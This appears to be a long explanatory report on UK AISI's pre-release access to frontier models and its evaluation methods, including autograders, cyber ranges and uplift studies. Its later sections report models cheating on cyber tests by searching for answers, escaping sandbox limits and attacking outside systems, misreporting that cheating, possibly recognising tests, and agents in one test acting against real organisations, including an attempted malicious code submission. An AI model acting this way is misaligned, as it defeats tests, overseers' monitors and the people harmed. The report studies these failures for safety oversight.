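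Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a partial solution on the day of the encryption disclosure. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to train its successor, to keep AI from improving itself beyond human control. The wait would also give outside testers two or three months to examine a model before it helped build the next one, if the law gave them access.

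### Legal powers

The European Union has gone furthest towards a right to test. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or request the source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

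Under these powers, a company cannot simply decline, as it can with AISI. But the Act covers models that are on the EU market and exempts research and development before that point, so the AI Office has no general right to examine a model that a company is still training or uses only for its own research. AISI has tested many models before their release, although it has no right to demand access.

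An American law could reach further, because most of the companies are American. Amodei has asked Congress to require risk assessments and embedded outside evaluators, and to let the government block the training or release of a model that is too dangerous. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but start-ups can't. His objection is strongest when a rule covers small firms that adapt an existing model for one customer, and weaker when it covers only the few companies training frontier models, because they could pay for the checks.

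### Evaluators inside the companies

Several developers have begun to let outsiders work inside their offices. On 12 September Amodei promised independent evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same within hours. Later that month, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a commitment to independent external auditors or evaluators.

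Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to the safety of its models, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Its main partner is METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

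OpenAI announced its arrangements a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares both companies' main arrangements.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Few, as described above | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public |
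| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | A narrow, agreed investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their own controls | Six people for four months; agreed models, periods and questions | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That training run only; a second study is under discussion | Terms not detailed in the announcement |
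| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Public findings, but not on internal-only models |

A fourth firm at OpenAI, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Even the narrower of these arrangements give evaluators things an API does not. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with engineers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists questions that nobody could answer from a finished model alone, such as whether training rewards a model for undermining its controls and whether models undermine them during internal use. This kind of access is the best remedy so far for the gap before release, because evaluators don't have to wait for a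 launch.

OpenAI still decides much of what the outside researchers can see. It may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), and Apollo can interview only employees OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI agreed not to hide evidence merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain publicly how the restrictions affected its conclusions, so readers can see where the evidence is thin. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also describes the conditions its staff will work under. The governments' testing agreements are less open than these arrangements.

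The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar complaints. They may hold a grievance, but the published terms support the main point, since six weeks with one set of tests is less access than an employee has.

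### Paid auditors

Commercial firms could check AI developers as accountants check a company's books. Anthropic has begun working with Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, on evaluations and adversarial testing. A commercial market can grow faster than a government institute because it pays higher salaries, and developers could hire a firm at any stage of a model's development.

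An auditor has reason to keep its client happy. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially, but a specialist firm with few possible clients could struggle to stay financially independent. Nonprofits face some of the same pressure, because developers choose them too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set the requirements for testing firms and that Britain's national accreditation body certify those that meet them. Certification would make it harder for a developer to hire an incompetent auditor, but the developer could still choose the most lenient certified one.

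Private auditors also lack governments' classified knowledge about weapons. A government would still need its own access to the model for tests that depend on this knowledge, or would have to lend its experts to the auditors.

### The case for staying voluntary

Supporters of voluntary access can point to its speed. AISI started testing within months of being founded, while a statute would have taken years and might have described models no longer in use. They also argue that engineers speak more freely to a tester who cannot fine their employer, and that a company will give a trusted partner more than the law would require. De Zoete made this argument in his September letter, crediting AISI's "trusted relationships" for its ability to test the models that mark the largest advances.

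The events of the autumn give some support to the claim about speed. Ministers and officials apparently settled the dispute in less than three weeks, which is faster than most court cases. The early test of GPT-6 Astra also shows that voluntary access can produce results that EU law does not guarantee.

The evidence for the claim about depth is weaker. After three years of cooperation, AISI still often lacks fine-tuning access, while METR obtained far more access from Anthropic in about a month. Because METR's access is also voluntary, the difference doesn't prove that AISI needs a law, but it suggests that AISI could have bargained for more or that companies give more under public pressure. Candour was also limited. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation for withholding Mythos 5.1, and the public learned of the wider White House request from the press.

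A British law would probably not have prevented the interruption. The obstacle was the American government, and Anthropic would have had strong reason to obey its own government over Britain's. Britain could have threatened to keep Anthropic's products off its market, but that threat would have had little force when the model was available only to selected American organisations. A legal duty might still have forced Anthropic to refuse formally and state its reasons, and might have given ministers a legal basis for their appeals rather than only a friendly relationship.

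Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue instead that AISI should find useful work that does not depend on seeing models before release. They suggest research on ways to verify developers' claims about their systems and to trace the actions of AI agents. AISI could continue this work if Washington blocked early access again, but ministers would not learn from it what an unreleased model can do.

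## Measuring what a model can do

For its first technical post, AISI (2024) recorded whether models complied with harmful requests, answered questions correctly and completed tasks. Compliance mainly reflects a model's safeguards. Testers measure ability by correctness and completion, using methods that range from question lists that software can mark to trials that take human participants weeks. AISI can run the faster methods on every new model. The slower ones give better evidence of what a person could do with a model's help, but they take too long to repeat for each release.

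### Automatically graded questions

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has one question set for biology and one for chemistry, each with over 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. Multiple-choice questions would be easier to mark, but a model can often find the right option by ruling out the wrong ones. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen write in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that open-ended questions are also closer to the way people use chatbots. AISI keeps both sets private so that the questions are less likely to appear in a model's training data.

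Answers are usually 100 to 400 words long, and experts would take too long to mark hundreds of them by hand. AISI therefore uses an autograder, a second language model that compares each answer with the experts' marking guidance. It grades answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and records refusals separately. For example, a model that refuses half the questions and gets the rest right scores 50% on the whole set but 100% on the questions it attempted, and the second figure is a better guide to its knowledge.

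AISI rechecks the autograder when it tests a much more capable model or one from an unfamiliar family. Experts typically mark 50 of the new model's answers from each question set, and testers compare these marks with the autograder's using Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha equals 1 − D/E, where D is the disagreement between the graders and E is the disagreement expected by chance, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically see values of 0.75 to 0.90 for finished question sets. They also check whether the autograder is harsher on people than on models, because this would make models look better than experts.

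The experts who provided the human baseline had PhDs in relevant subjects or equivalent professional experience. They scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. The AI Security Institute's Trends Report gives models' scores relative to these figures, which can mislead a quick reader. A model that beats the biology experts by 60% has earned about 61% of the marks (38 × 1.6), so it still misses more than a third of them.

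A baseline also depends on the experts' working conditions and pay. For an earlier set of more than 600 questions, they had web search and up to an hour, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that when people received a base rate for each answer and a bonus for each correct one, some typed a brief wrong answer to a hard question and moved on. These answers lower the human score and make the models look better by comparison. Before recruiting for large experiments, AISI now asks colleagues how they would cheat the payment scheme.

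A score above the baseline is good evidence that a model knows more of the material than a typical expert in the group, though specialists answering only questions about their own subject would probably do better than 38%. The score is much weaker evidence that the model could guide someone through an experiment, since a short answer requires little planning. AISI has tried to get closer to real use by asking models about experiments that have gone wrong. Some of these questions include photographs like those a beginner in the lab might send for advice.

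### Long written tasks

In a long-form task, the model writes a protocol, the full step-by-step instructions for a piece of laboratory work. A human expert would need several hours to write a perfect one. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, gives a harmless example in which the model explains how to engineer a petunia that resists a pesticide without spreading the change to other plants. The testers run the task with web search, without it, and with a selection of relevant papers. In some versions, another copy of the model criticises the first draft, and the model then revises it.

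An autograder marks the protocol from 0 to 10 against a rubric. AISI considers a protocol feasible if it scores 5 or above, meaning no fundamental component is missing. Each level of the rubric includes all the requirements of the levels below it, and the autograder works upwards until it finds a requirement the protocol fails to meet. Missing one low-level requirement can therefore hold an otherwise excellent protocol at 2, so the autograder also awards partial credit for everything the model got right. It marks each protocol ten times, and the testers report the median.

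On the petunia task, the autograder judged 86% of the protocols from OpenAI's o1-preview feasible, and 61% of those from an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human experts then marked a small sample of the protocols it had judged feasible and lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. The autograder had often accepted a generic description of the piece of DNA that would carry the new gene, although the rubric required the model to name the specific piece. The experts had followed the rubric closely and had not applied stricter standards.

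Pencharz and colleagues do not say how many protocols scored below 5, so readers cannot calculate a corrected figure for o1-preview from their results. But the disagreement makes the percentages unreliable as measures of feasibility. The ranking of the two models is safer, because an autograder that scores both too generously may still rank them correctly. Rewriting the rubric helps, but improving a rubric for petunias does little for tasks in other fields, and experts have to start again for each new protocol.

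The method had no human baseline when the AI Security Institute (AISI) published it. By December 2025, AISI was comparing models' protocols with the work of PhD-level experts and had tested selected protocols in a laboratory. Those laboratory tests are stronger evidence than any autograder's score, because a high score on the rubric means only that the written plan contains the necessary parts. Someone who follows the plan may still fail in the laboratory, where much of the difficulty is working out why an experiment went wrong.

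### Agent tasks

Agent tasks require the model to act. In a capture-the-flag task, the most common kind in cyber testing, the model gets tools such as a command line and access to a target system with a weakness. It has to find and exploit the weakness to reach a short piece of hidden text, the flag. Software can check the flag exactly, which avoids the disputes over marking that affect written protocols. AISI runs many of its tests on Inspect, which it released as open-source software in 2024. Outside researchers can also use Inspect to run their own tests.

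AISI sorts its cyber tasks into four levels according to the person who could do them. The glossary of the Trends Report by the AI Security Institute defines them as follows:

- **Technical non-expert:** a novice in security with some technical background, such as a data analyst.
- **Apprentice:** someone with one to three years of professional security experience.
- **Practitioner:** someone with three to ten years of experience, or a technical specialist in one part of the field.
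- **Expert:** a veteran with at least ten years of experience.

The same report's summary describes apprentice level as less than one year of experience. The scores are the same under both definitions, but a minister who reads that models can do an apprentice's work might picture either a recent recruit or someone with three years in the job.

Models can also be measured against humans by task length, the time a human expert needs to finish a task. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, human experts have made timed attempts at over a third of the tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite. Experts estimated how long the rest would take. The six longest tasks, of eight hours or more, have only a few human timings between them, so this measure is least certain at the task lengths the strongest models now reach.

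Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* by the AI Security Institute (AISI). This is strong evidence of skill at finding and exploiting a particular weakness, but it does not establish that the model can do an experienced professional's job, because each task tests one skill in isolation. AISI saw the same difficulty in a biology design task, where models could retrieve the right components from online databases but struggled to put them together in the correct order.

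The institutes have not yet settled how to run agent tests. Their international network, NAAIMES, issued a guide to good practice in July 2026 that does not cover agent tests, safeguard tests or expert assessments (NAAIMES, 2026). The network said agent tests raise further questions, such as how to design the scaffold and how to isolate the agent, and referred readers to other guides.

### Cyber ranges and "The Last Ones"

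A cyber range tests whether a model can connect many steps into one attack. Even a model with a 95% chance of getting past each of 32 steps would reach the end only 19% of the time if it could not retry any of them. Real models can retry, and much of their success on a range depends on noticing a dead end and trying another route.

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a 32-step range. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words that it reads or writes) in each attempt. Testers record how many steps it completes and whether it finishes. The time a human expert would need, about 20 hours, is an estimate, so there is no record of how often experts finish or get stuck.

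Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had improved the model without announcing a new one, so the name did not reflect the change.

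It is tempting to conclude that the newer checkpoint was twice as reliable. Ten attempts are too few for that. If a model has a fixed chance of finishing the range, the number of completions in ten attempts will still vary by luck. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples, gives a range of underlying success rates that are compatible with a result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

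Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 completions in 10 attempts, p is 0.3 and the formula becomes (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, which gives an interval from about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it becomes (0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or about 31% to 83%. The table shows intervals calculated the same way for other results from AISI's ranges, including Kimi K3's single completion.

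| Model | Range | Completed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

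The intervals for the two Mythos checkpoints overlap widely, and a direct comparison using Fisher's exact test also shows no clear difference. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 successes about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 30% from one of 60%, AISI would need roughly 42 attempts with each checkpoint. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that could require more than 8 billion tokens for one comparison on one range.

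The newer checkpoint was probably better, since it also finished Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, which no model had finished before. The completions on The Last Ones alone are not enough to show that it was better.

Ten attempts are enough for the more basic finding that a model can finish the range, since a single completion proves it. Three completions make it unlikely that the true success rate is only a few per cent. Even if the rate were 11%, the bottom of the interval for the first checkpoint, ten independent attempts would produce at least one completion about 68% of the time. Ten failures are harder to interpret, because the formula used for that interval still allows a true success rate of up to 28%.

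Tests on ranges normally use small samples. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the test in which its agents attacked real websites compared seven models on two ranges in 122 runs, an average of fewer than nine per model on each range.

The interval also covers only the variation between repeated attempts on one simulated network. More attempts would not show whether that network resembles a real company's. AISI's two ranges have no active defenders, so it limited its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended business networks. It plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

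Testers also have to look at where a model failed. Cooling Tower simulates a site that runs industrial equipment. The first Mythos checkpoint could not finish it because it got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so the test did not measure what it could do with the industrial part. The failure was therefore poor evidence that power stations or factories were safe from it.

### Trials with human participants

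AISI runs what it calls human uplift studies to measure directly how much a model helps a person. The tests above don't measure this, because it depends on the person as well as the model. A beginner may ask the wrong question or misunderstand a correct answer. In an uplift study, one group works on a task with a model and the internet, or with a model alone, while a control group, the human baseline, has only the internet. The score is the difference between the two groups' results.

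The AI Security Institute asked people without relevant expertise to write a protocol for recovering a virus in a laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who used only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The whole interval is well above 1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, which are successes divided by failures, so it does not mean that people with a model were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. Suppose that 10% of the control group had succeeded. Their odds would be 1 to 9, and multiplying by 4.7 gives a success rate of 34% for the other group, which is 3.4 times as high. If 40% of the control group had succeeded, the other group's rate would be 76%, less than twice as high. The Trends Report gives the ratio without the two success rates,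 so readers cannot tell whether models made a rare achievement fairly common or a common one very common, and that difference is important for judging danger.

The participants also only had to write protocols, not carry them out. AISI has studied laboratory work as well, and reported that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. The model's advice may have helped them, but keener or more careful participants may also have asked more questions. This finding is weaker than the one about writing because there are no published results for a control group.

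In two randomised trials from a study of voters, people who researched political issues with a chatbot became better informed, but people who searched the internet themselves improved by almost exactly the same amount. Without the second group as a control, researchers might have credited the chatbot with an effect that ordinary searching also has.

People also act as attackers in tests of safeguards. Expert red-teamers try to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that works across many kinds of harmful request, and AISI records how long they need. For biological misuse, this took 10 minutes with one leading system and over 7 hours with another released six months later. The measure is easy to understand, but it depends on who is attacking and on which weaknesses are already public. The 10-minute attack, for example, used a known weakness. The measure also doesn't show whether the extracted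 answers were accurate enough to be dangerous.

The main disadvantage of human trials is that they are slow. Participants may work for weeks, and developers may have released a better model by the time researchers have analysed the results. Pencharz and colleagues described the trials as too slow and expensive to use at scale. AISI designed its long-form tasks as a cheaper substitute. When the two methods agree on one model, researchers have more reason to trust the long-form tasks on the next, but Pencharz and colleagues were unsure whether the tasks could predict success in the laboratory.

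### Elicitation

Every score depends partly on the testers' skill. A model may fail because it lacks an ability, or because the testers gave it vague instructions and awkward tools. Elicitation is the work of improving the prompts, tools and computing budget until the model performs as well as it can. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. A tester who neglects this work may easily mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one.

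In a two-week experiment, the AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect of improving the scaffold around one leading model without changing the model itself. Its researchers rewrote the instructions, gave the model a better command-line tool and reorganised the agent for longer tasks. AISI reports that the model's success rate on cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised scaffold needed, so an attacker using it could make almost eight attempts with the tokens otherwise needed for one.

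The Trends Report is inconsistent about which tasks were used to measure the 10-point gain. Its text places the improvement on AISI's "development set", the tasks used to tune the scaffold, while a caption describes the development tasks as separate from those in the comparison. If researchers tune and measure a scaffold on the same tasks, some of the gain may come from tricks that work only there. The gain is therefore solid evidence if the caption is right, but it was probably smaller on new tasks if the text is right.

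The best scaffolds often come from outside the testing institute. In late 2024, the best outside scaffold raised the strongest model's success rate on SWE-bench, a public test of software engineering, by almost 40%. For a long time, a new model with a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. The gap has since narrowed, though the AI Security Institute could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the test had become too easy to show a difference.

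A model's score also depends on its computing budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets between ten and a thousand times the usual size. When a model's working text became too long, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary so that the model could continue. Models could also try again after a wrong answer. Larger budgets raised scores substantially in cyber tasks, advanced mathematics and other areas, and newer models generally reached higher scores at the largest budgets.

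A low token budget can therefore hide the progress of the models that governments most want to know about. AISI still uses a small fixed budget to compare cyber models over time, because the results would otherwise be too high to measure. Larger budgets are more relevant for judging danger. Even 100 million tokens on The Last Ones were not enough to find the limit of what Mythos Preview could do, since the model was still improving when the tokens ran out.

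The feedback a model gets during a test also matters. In the cyber tests that McFadyen and colleagues used, the software told the model when it had completed a task. This seems realistic for hacking, because intruders usually know whether they have got in. It would be less so for a beginner's laboratory protocol, where the first sign of a mistake may be a failed experiment weeks later.

By July 2025, AISI had standardised its elicitation across teams. Under its protocol, researchers first measure the model with a basic set-up to see how much each technique adds. They run a small pilot before the full experiment, keep test answers from leaking into the tuning, and check for basic failures, such as a tool that the model cannot operate. They also report techniques that did not work so that colleagues don't repeat them. Some of the work still depends on researchers' skill, and a method that helps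 one model may do nothing for another.

How much elicitation is appropriate depends on the attacker. A government's hackers could spend months on a scaffold, while an amateur will probably just type requests into a chatbot. Ideally, testers would measure the model once for each kind of user. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen described AISI's practice in 2024 as a compromise, in which testers tried every technique likely to help and reported one estimate of the upper limit of what the model could do. That estimate is suitable for warning about skilled attackers, but it overstates what most people could do with the model today. The gap may narrow if tools that only experts use now become part of ordinary chatbots.

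### The joint tests of 2024

The American and British tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 might have shown how much a result depends on the tester. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the first exercise as a joint evaluation, but the institutes worked in parallel and ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Only the American institute had results for biology.

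The technical report on the o1 exercise, from US AISI and UK AISI (2024), includes a British set of agent tasks for software and AI development, with its own methodology. Dividing the work lets two small teams run more tests in the short time before a release, but then neither institute's results can be used to check the other's. If a poor scaffold had held the model back in the British tests, the American tests might not have revealed it. To find such errors, both institutes would have to run some of the same tasks, each with its own scaffold.

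### Stopping a test early

Better elicitation makes tests more expensive, so AISI has looked for runs it can skip. Testers usually give every task the same number of attempts, fixed in advance. A model that has solved an easy task nine times will almost certainly solve it a tenth time, so testers learn very little from the last attempt.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that can end a test early. As results come in, it updates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true score. It stops the test when the interval is narrow enough for the testers' purpose or when further attempts no longer change it. Otherwise, the test runs to its planned end. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because one rare success at a dangerous task may be the test's most important result.

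*Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool optstop, reports that in trials on public benchmarks the tool saved between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts without affecting the estimated scores. These savings are for a test with 200 questions and ten attempts at each, so about 60 to 860 of the 2,000 planned attempts would have been enough.

Cyber ranges leave far fewer attempts to cut. After ten attempts at The Last Ones, the interval for Mythos Preview was still about 50 percentage points wide. AISI acknowledges that the tool may save less on tests with fewer planned attempts, although each attempt avoided matters more when the task is long. The tool may help with ranges mainly by freeing computing time on question sets, which AISI could use to run more range attempts.

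## Checking that a test result can be trusted

More attempts make a score more precise, but they do not correct an error that affects every attempt the same way. If a tool crashes whenever the model calls it, a thousand runs will precisely measure how the model performs without that tool. A score that is too low can leave ministers unprepared for a dangerous model, while a score that is too high can lead them to restrict a harmless model and makes the institute's next warning easier to dismiss.

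### Scores that are too low

Testers can look for signs of weak elicitation in the record of the run, since the score alone doesn't show them. The model may repeat a command that has already failed, or run out of tokens while still making progress, as Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones. Testers can check by changing one part of the set-up, such as the token budget, and repeating some of the runs. If the score rises, the old score partly reflected the set-up. If it stays the same after several such changes, the limit is more likely to be the model itself, although another team might still find a change that works.

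Broken tasks also lower scores. A file may be missing, or the instructions may forbid the only way to reach the answer. If 10 of 100 tasks are impossible, a model that can solve 90% of the rest scores 81%, and a perfect model scores 90%. Testers should suspect a task that every model fails, or one that weak models solve but strong models fail. The surest check is for someone to solve the task in the intended way before any model tries it.

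The builders can't make this check when they know of no route. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, AISI's hardest cyber range so far, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it. Those failures alone could not show whether the model was too weak or the range was impossible. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, which proved it was solvable. However, "every completed run" may leave out runs that stopped early, and a reader would need to know how many did and why.

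A model could also fail on purpose, or behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found Mythos Preview privately considering that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. This makes good behaviour or a low score in a test weaker evidence of what the model would do elsewhere, though it does not prove that the model underperformed.

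### Scores that are too high

A model will look more able than it is if its training data included the test's answers or if it finds a published solution online during the test. Private question sets, like AISI's in biology and chemistry, stay out of training data as long as nobody posts them. ExploitBench is public, so models trained after its release are more likely to have been trained on text about its vulnerabilities.

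Testers can look for such a leak by writing new questions of the same difficulty. A model that gets 80% on the published questions and 55% on the new ones has probably memorised some of the answers. An online search is easier to detect because it appears in the record of the run.

Automated graders make mistakes in both directions. Let t be the share of a model's answers that are truly correct, s the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The reported score is then:

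t × s + (1 − t) × f

If a grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, a model that is right 40% of the time scores 44%, and a model that is right 80% of the time scores 78%. The grader's errors raise the weaker model's score, lower the stronger model's score and reduce the gap between them from 40 points to 34.

To estimate how often a grader accepts bad answers and how often it rejects good ones, experts have to mark some of the answers it accepted and some it rejected. On the petunia task, they marked only protocols that the autograder had accepted, so they could discover that it was too lenient, but not how many good protocols it had rejected.

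A grader may also favour long answers, or answers from a model related to it, and still agree with experts on average. In 2025 the AI Security Institute introduced a statistical framework, *LLM judges on trial*, for assessing the graders and answering the test's main question in the same analysis. The analysis can include separate terms for the model that wrote an answer, the grader that marked it and the answer's length. If a grader's marks rise with length and the experts' marks don't, the analysts can correct for the difference, but they cannot detect a bias that the experts share.

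### AISI's study of cheating

A model can also reach the right answer by forbidden means, and software that checks only the flag will still give it credit. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (21 July 2026) measured how often models try this. It counted an action as cheating if it broke the task's rules or went outside the task's scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. The tasks required hacking, but only within set limits, and nobody prompted the models to cheat. A separate language model, the monitor, reviewed the actions and reasoning in each run and recorded whether the tested model had tried to cheat at any point.

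All five models tried to cheat. The detected cheating rates below come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The last column illustrates what the true rates would be if the monitor had missed one in five cheating runs and raised no false alarms.

| Model | Developer | Runs with a detected attempt | If the monitor missed one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
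| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% (67 of 475) | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | 11.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | 9.8% |

AISI calls its cheating rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. The researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, which can make a monitor miss more real cases. They estimated how much it missed by running it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. Those examples would not include attempts too subtle for people to notice, so the estimate may be too low.

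The measured cheating rates are lower bounds only if false alarms are rare. The formula for graders also applies to monitors. If 10% of runs involved cheating, a monitor that caught 95% of those runs and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would flag about 14% of all runs.

The ranking of the OpenAI models means little, because the 95% Wilson interval for GPT-5.4 runs from about 11% to 18%, which includes the rates for the other two. The interval is probably too narrow, since it treats every run as independent, and repeated attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. Across developers, AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. AISI thinks the way a developer trains a model has a large effect on this.

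Models from different developers also cheated in different ways. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI models mostly searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems outside the task, while the Claude models bypassed the test environment's restrictions. AISI's summary reports cheating in "all of our capability evaluations", but the study's data come only from cyber tests, and a model answering biology questions without tools has far fewer ways to cheat.

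An attempt to cheat does not necessarily raise the score. AISI staff manually review transcripts for every capability result the institute publishes, and to the best of its knowledge, no model has raised a published score by cheating. AISI cannot guarantee this, because undetected cheating would look like an honest success. Cheating did significantly affect METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

When testers catch a model cheating, they still have to decide how to score the run. Suppose GPT-5.4 had solved the task without cheating in 200 of its 475 runs. If the testers count the 67 cheating runs as failures, the model scores 42%, and if they leave those runs out, it scores 49%. The 42% is too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. The 49% is probably too high if models cheat mostly when they are stuck on a hard task.

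Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. Models did not consistently admit trying to cheat, and they described their attempts as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they may have misunderstood the rules.

The models' written reasoning was not much better as evidence. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it controls when it reasons in text. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating cases, the reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action. In other cases, models wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it. AISI could not make this comparison for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

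### Reading transcripts

A transcript records what a model wrote and did during a run and what happened as a result. Testers can read it to find misleading results, such as a failure caused by a crashed tool or a success that came from a copied answer. Transcripts are hard to read in full because there is so much text, especially on cyber ranges, so testers use software to choose the passages that people should read.

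In October 2026 the AI Security Institute released Transect, a free tool that helps testers follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. CAISI built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. Such a search can uncover an inflated score long after the test if the institute kept the full record.

Anthropic has searched on a much larger scale. In four cyber tests built by the same outside company, a configuration error gave Claude models access to the open internet, although their instructions described a simulation without it. To look for similar cases, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet use, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged.

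The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but the sample is so small that, by the Wilson formula, finding all four is compatible with a search that catches only about half of such incidents. Claude was also reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models, so it might make the same mistakes they did about what was allowed.

### The incident in AISI's own testing

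Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in one of AISI's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. The test was itself a kind of check, meant to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope, in 10 of its 122 runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but the person reviewing the code rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

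Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The other five models did not do so in any of their 44 runs. These figures are poor estimates of how often the models would behave this way elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions during one long effort, and later agents used what earlier ones had left online. The runs were therefore not independent of each other, although the usual formulas for repeated attempts assume that they are.

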